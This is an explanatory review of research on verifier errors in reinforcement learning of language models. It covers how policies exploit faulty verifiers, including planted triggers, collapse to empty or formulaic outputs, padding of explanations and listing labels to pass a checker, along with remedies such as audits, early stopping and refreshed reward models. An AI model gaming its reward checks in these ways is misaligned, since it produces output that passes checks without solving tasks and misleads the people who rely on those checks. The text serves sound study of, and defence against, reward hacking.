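For a 0/1 verifier, the greatest danger is a wrong response that the verifier accepts reliably and the policy can easily produce. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled experiments on arithmetic tasks in which researchers made the verifier accept wrong responses that contained a trigger, such as a particular word. In the worst case, training ended with a pass@1 of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. With another trigger, an opening phrase, pass@1 levelled off at 64.3%.

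The damage depended on how often the starting model produced the trigger and how much the trigger raised a response's expected advantage. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm. If the policy solves 60% of problems honestly, a response that uses this trigger earns 0.5 on average, which is below the group's mean, so training discourages it. On a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, the same trigger would earn far more than honest attempts. Hard prompts therefore raise the advantage of shortcuts, as well as making correct responses harder to find.

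Similar failures occur without a planted error. In one run with a language model as judge, 94% of outputs became the same short, formulaic heading. With another judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty responses, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps. Gupta and Joshi also report a case in which researchers used a process reward model, which is trained to score reasoning steps, to reward whole responses. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%.

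Even an exact program can become a less reliable source of reward during training if it checks the wrong thing. In one logic task, the policy was supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels in the response were right. Policies learned to list the labels one by one. The proxy and true scores began to separate near step 250, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500.

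The leaky MBPP tests are an important counterexample because the policy didn't learn to exploit them. Each faulty set of tests accepts different wrong programs, so there isn't one trick that works on all of them.

Reward reliability also depends on the policy's existing behaviour. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers fine-tuned six models on examples of which 1.2% contained reward hacking. Two of them, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

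### Errors that many prompts share

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation for why training amplifies some false positives and suppresses others. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. With only 100 possible answers, they could calculate the probability of every response exactly. Each problem's verifier accepted one wrong answer, so the false-positive rate stayed constant while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

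Before training, about 13% of accepted responses were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, an average of 16% of accepted responses were wrong after training, and accuracy was 84%. The second result varied widely between seeds, and the share of wrong responses fell in about half of them. At three times the learning rate, the shared error grew in all ten seeds.

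The effect comes from shared parameters. When a verifier rejects a wrong answer, the negative advantage lowers that answer's probability on other problems too. Penalties on the other problems therefore counteract an error that only one verifier accepts, but not one that every verifier accepts. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

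Li and colleagues derive a rough threshold under simplifying assumptions. A wrong answer gains on the correct one if the share of its probability on problems where it is accepted exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. If that share is 50%, the error grows while the pass rate is 40% but shrinks once the pass rate reaches 60%. The full calculation also weights each problem by how strongly its updates affect the others. Real training departs from these assumptions, and they don't use the threshold to predict final results.

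In GRPO with groups of 8, the share of accepted responses that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when the verifier accepted the error on one problem, and rose by 66 points when it accepted the error on all of them. The share began to rise rather than fall when the verifier accepted the error on about 27% of problems.

Two repairs that remove the same number of errors can improve accuracy by very different amounts. Li and colleagues gave the verifier both a shared error and a separate error for each problem, then removed one kind or the other. Removing the shared error gave accuracy 8 points higher than removing the separate ones, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate.

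A strong KL penalty preserves the starting model's ratio of wrong to correct responses among those the verifier accepts. This prevents shared errors from growing, but also stops training from suppressing isolated ones. In the case with separate errors, raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

This account fits both the leaky MBPP tests, where the errors are specific to a task, and the formulaic outputs that fooled judges, which work almost everywhere. But nobody has measured the overlap in those experiments, and Li and colleagues present the connection as a hypothesis. Their toy model can't show how similar two long, differently worded errors must be to reinforce each other.

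### Optimistic verifiers

The direction of a verifier's errors also affects what the policy learns. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used imperfect verifiers to train a 4-billion-parameter model to explain automated decisions to allow or block an action. The training used group-relative advantages, as GRPO does. Each decision followed explicit rules over ten features, so a program could determine which features mattered and calculate each explanation's true reward.

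Selection error, measured before training, is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the last column has two numbers, they come from two seeds.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True reward after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The exact true reward | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Features that are enough to determine the decision | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
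| Coverage of the features that matter | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| The true reward with 15% random errors in reading features | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The true reward with some features merged into one group | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |

The second and third verifiers tend to score explanations above their true value. Neither penalises irrelevant features, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. One explanation cited eight features when three were enough. In the first of the two runs with the second verifier, the proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667.

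The verifier that checked only the decision failed instead because nearly every response had the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, all responses within each group received the same reward, so the policy got no training signal. Merging some features did little harm because the verifier still ranked most explanations correctly. A language-model judge with a selection error of 9% on the training tasks did no measurable harm, and the policy trained with it reached a final true reward of 0.865.

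For the same amount of misranking, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. In replications with other software and models, training against the second verifier again did worse than training against the exact reward in all ten comparisons, seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for this difference, but none accounted for it. Their audit can therefore help predict the kind of failure, but not its size.

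### Does a verifier become less accurate?

Direct evidence that rewards become less accurate during training exists only for certain kinds of reward. Gupta and Joshi report that a process reward model became less accurate as reinforcement learning continued. In a run that used the policy's own majority answer as the reference, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. When a weak judge scored medical answers against a written list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, this share showed no such trend.

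Other evidence comes from comparing models without training them. One verifier that had no reference answers accepted 32% of wrong responses from weaker models but 83% from stronger ones, probably because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to recognise. A verifier's false-positive rate might also rise as a policy improves during training, but the errors a policy develops while training against the verifier aren't the same as a different model's errors.

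Gupta and Joshi treat it as a hypothesis that verifiers that compare responses with trusted answers or tests become less accurate as the policy changes. The MBPP runs are evidence against this, because the share of rewarded wrong programs didn't grow. Measuring the verifier's error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of each run would be a simple check.

### What the training record can't reveal

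Reward can rise while the success rate falls. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all responses are both accepted and correct. If the verifier later accepts 70% of responses and 45% of those are wrong, that share falls to 38.5%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record alone can't, in general, reveal whether the verifier is accepting wrong responses. Two tasks can have the same prompts, verifier and starting model, even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verifier's decisions, so the responses, rewards, probabilities and gradients follow the same distribution for both tasks. An algorithm that examines only this record must therefore report verifier errors equally often in both.

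Without information about correctness, an algorithm can't distinguish accepted errors from correct responses, so no method can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. A KL penalty doesn't avoid this problem, because it depends only on the probabilities of responses.

The proof rules out a general method that relies on the verifier's own feedback. It leaves room for monitoring by people, stronger models or trusted tests, which can add information about correctness. For example, someone who finds thousands of empty responses in the record can tell that something is wrong, but only because they know that an empty response can't solve the problem.

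Moya and colleagues also analyse when errors that the verifier accepts become more common. If these errors are already common among accepted responses, they contribute more to the update, which can make them even more common. Updates towards correct responses can strengthen or weaken this effect, depending on how much correct and wrong responses have in common.

In their language-model experiment, the model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of a 0.5-billion-parameter model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had deliberately made the shortcut easy to find by first fine-tuning the model on data in which 30% of examples used it. The experiment shows how far reward can exceed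 accuracy, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Audits and other remedies

Moya and colleagues audited accepted responses to find out which were actually correct, then used the results to correct the training. The correction lowers the probability of the errors found, leaving out any part of the change that would affect how fast acceptance grows. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, each reduction in accepted errors then produces an equal gain in correct responses. Auditing every accepted response raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them still gave 95.2%.

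If the verifier accepts half of the 5.3 million rollouts in a long run, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses means checking about 660,000. This is practical only if there is an accurate automatic check that is too slow or expensive to run on every response. The audits must also cover the kinds of error that the policy is learning.

In the arithmetic experiments with planted triggers, occasional access to a perfect verifier helped too. Gupta and Joshi report that when it was used every ten steps, training was delayed instead of plateauing. Preventing collapse required using it every two steps, and the policy still kept producing the trigger.

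Testing the verifier before training takes far fewer resources. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compares faulty and stricter verifiers on responses generated to be misleading. The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the stricter ones accepted none of these. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer alone reduced the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%.

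These rates describe bugs that Ray planted deliberately, so they aren't estimates for verifiers in use. Ray also replayed 100 mathematics cases through two existing checkers. The first accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses and could interpret 90 of the 100 cases. The second accepted no wrong responses but could interpret only 76 cases. Both accepted all 40 correct responses, though a checker that can interpret fewer formats could reject good answers elsewhere. Ray found loopholes using simple search and learning algorithms instead of a language model, so the study doesn't show which ones a policy would discover.

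Fixing a judge's known weaknesses can help during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers fine-tuned a judge on inputs that had fooled it. This cut the average number of false positives in a GRPO run from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search still found inputs that the improved judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. For the logic task, checking that each response still worked on an equivalent version of the problem kept the proxy and true scores almost equal.

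Refreshing a reward model addresses the change in the policy's responses more directly. Trainers collect preferences on current responses, train a new reward model on them and continue training the policy. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same distance $d$ among $k$ successive reward models would add $b\,d\ln k$ to the true reward. In the earlier example, four reward models would raise the result at 20 nats from 0.90 to 2.14. The estimate assumes that every new model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. The new judgements must also come from a reliable source. The majority-vote run updated its reference answers continually, and its rewards still became less accurate.

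Early stopping works with any reward, and its timing needn't be exact because the over-optimisation curve is flat near its peak. It requires a trusted measure of true performance, because the proxy reward keeps rising after true performance peaks. A small random audit can provide one. If 300 randomly sampled accepted responses contain no errors, the error rate among all accepted responses at that point in training is below 1% with 95% confidence. A later policy may produce different errors, so the audit needs repeating as training continues.
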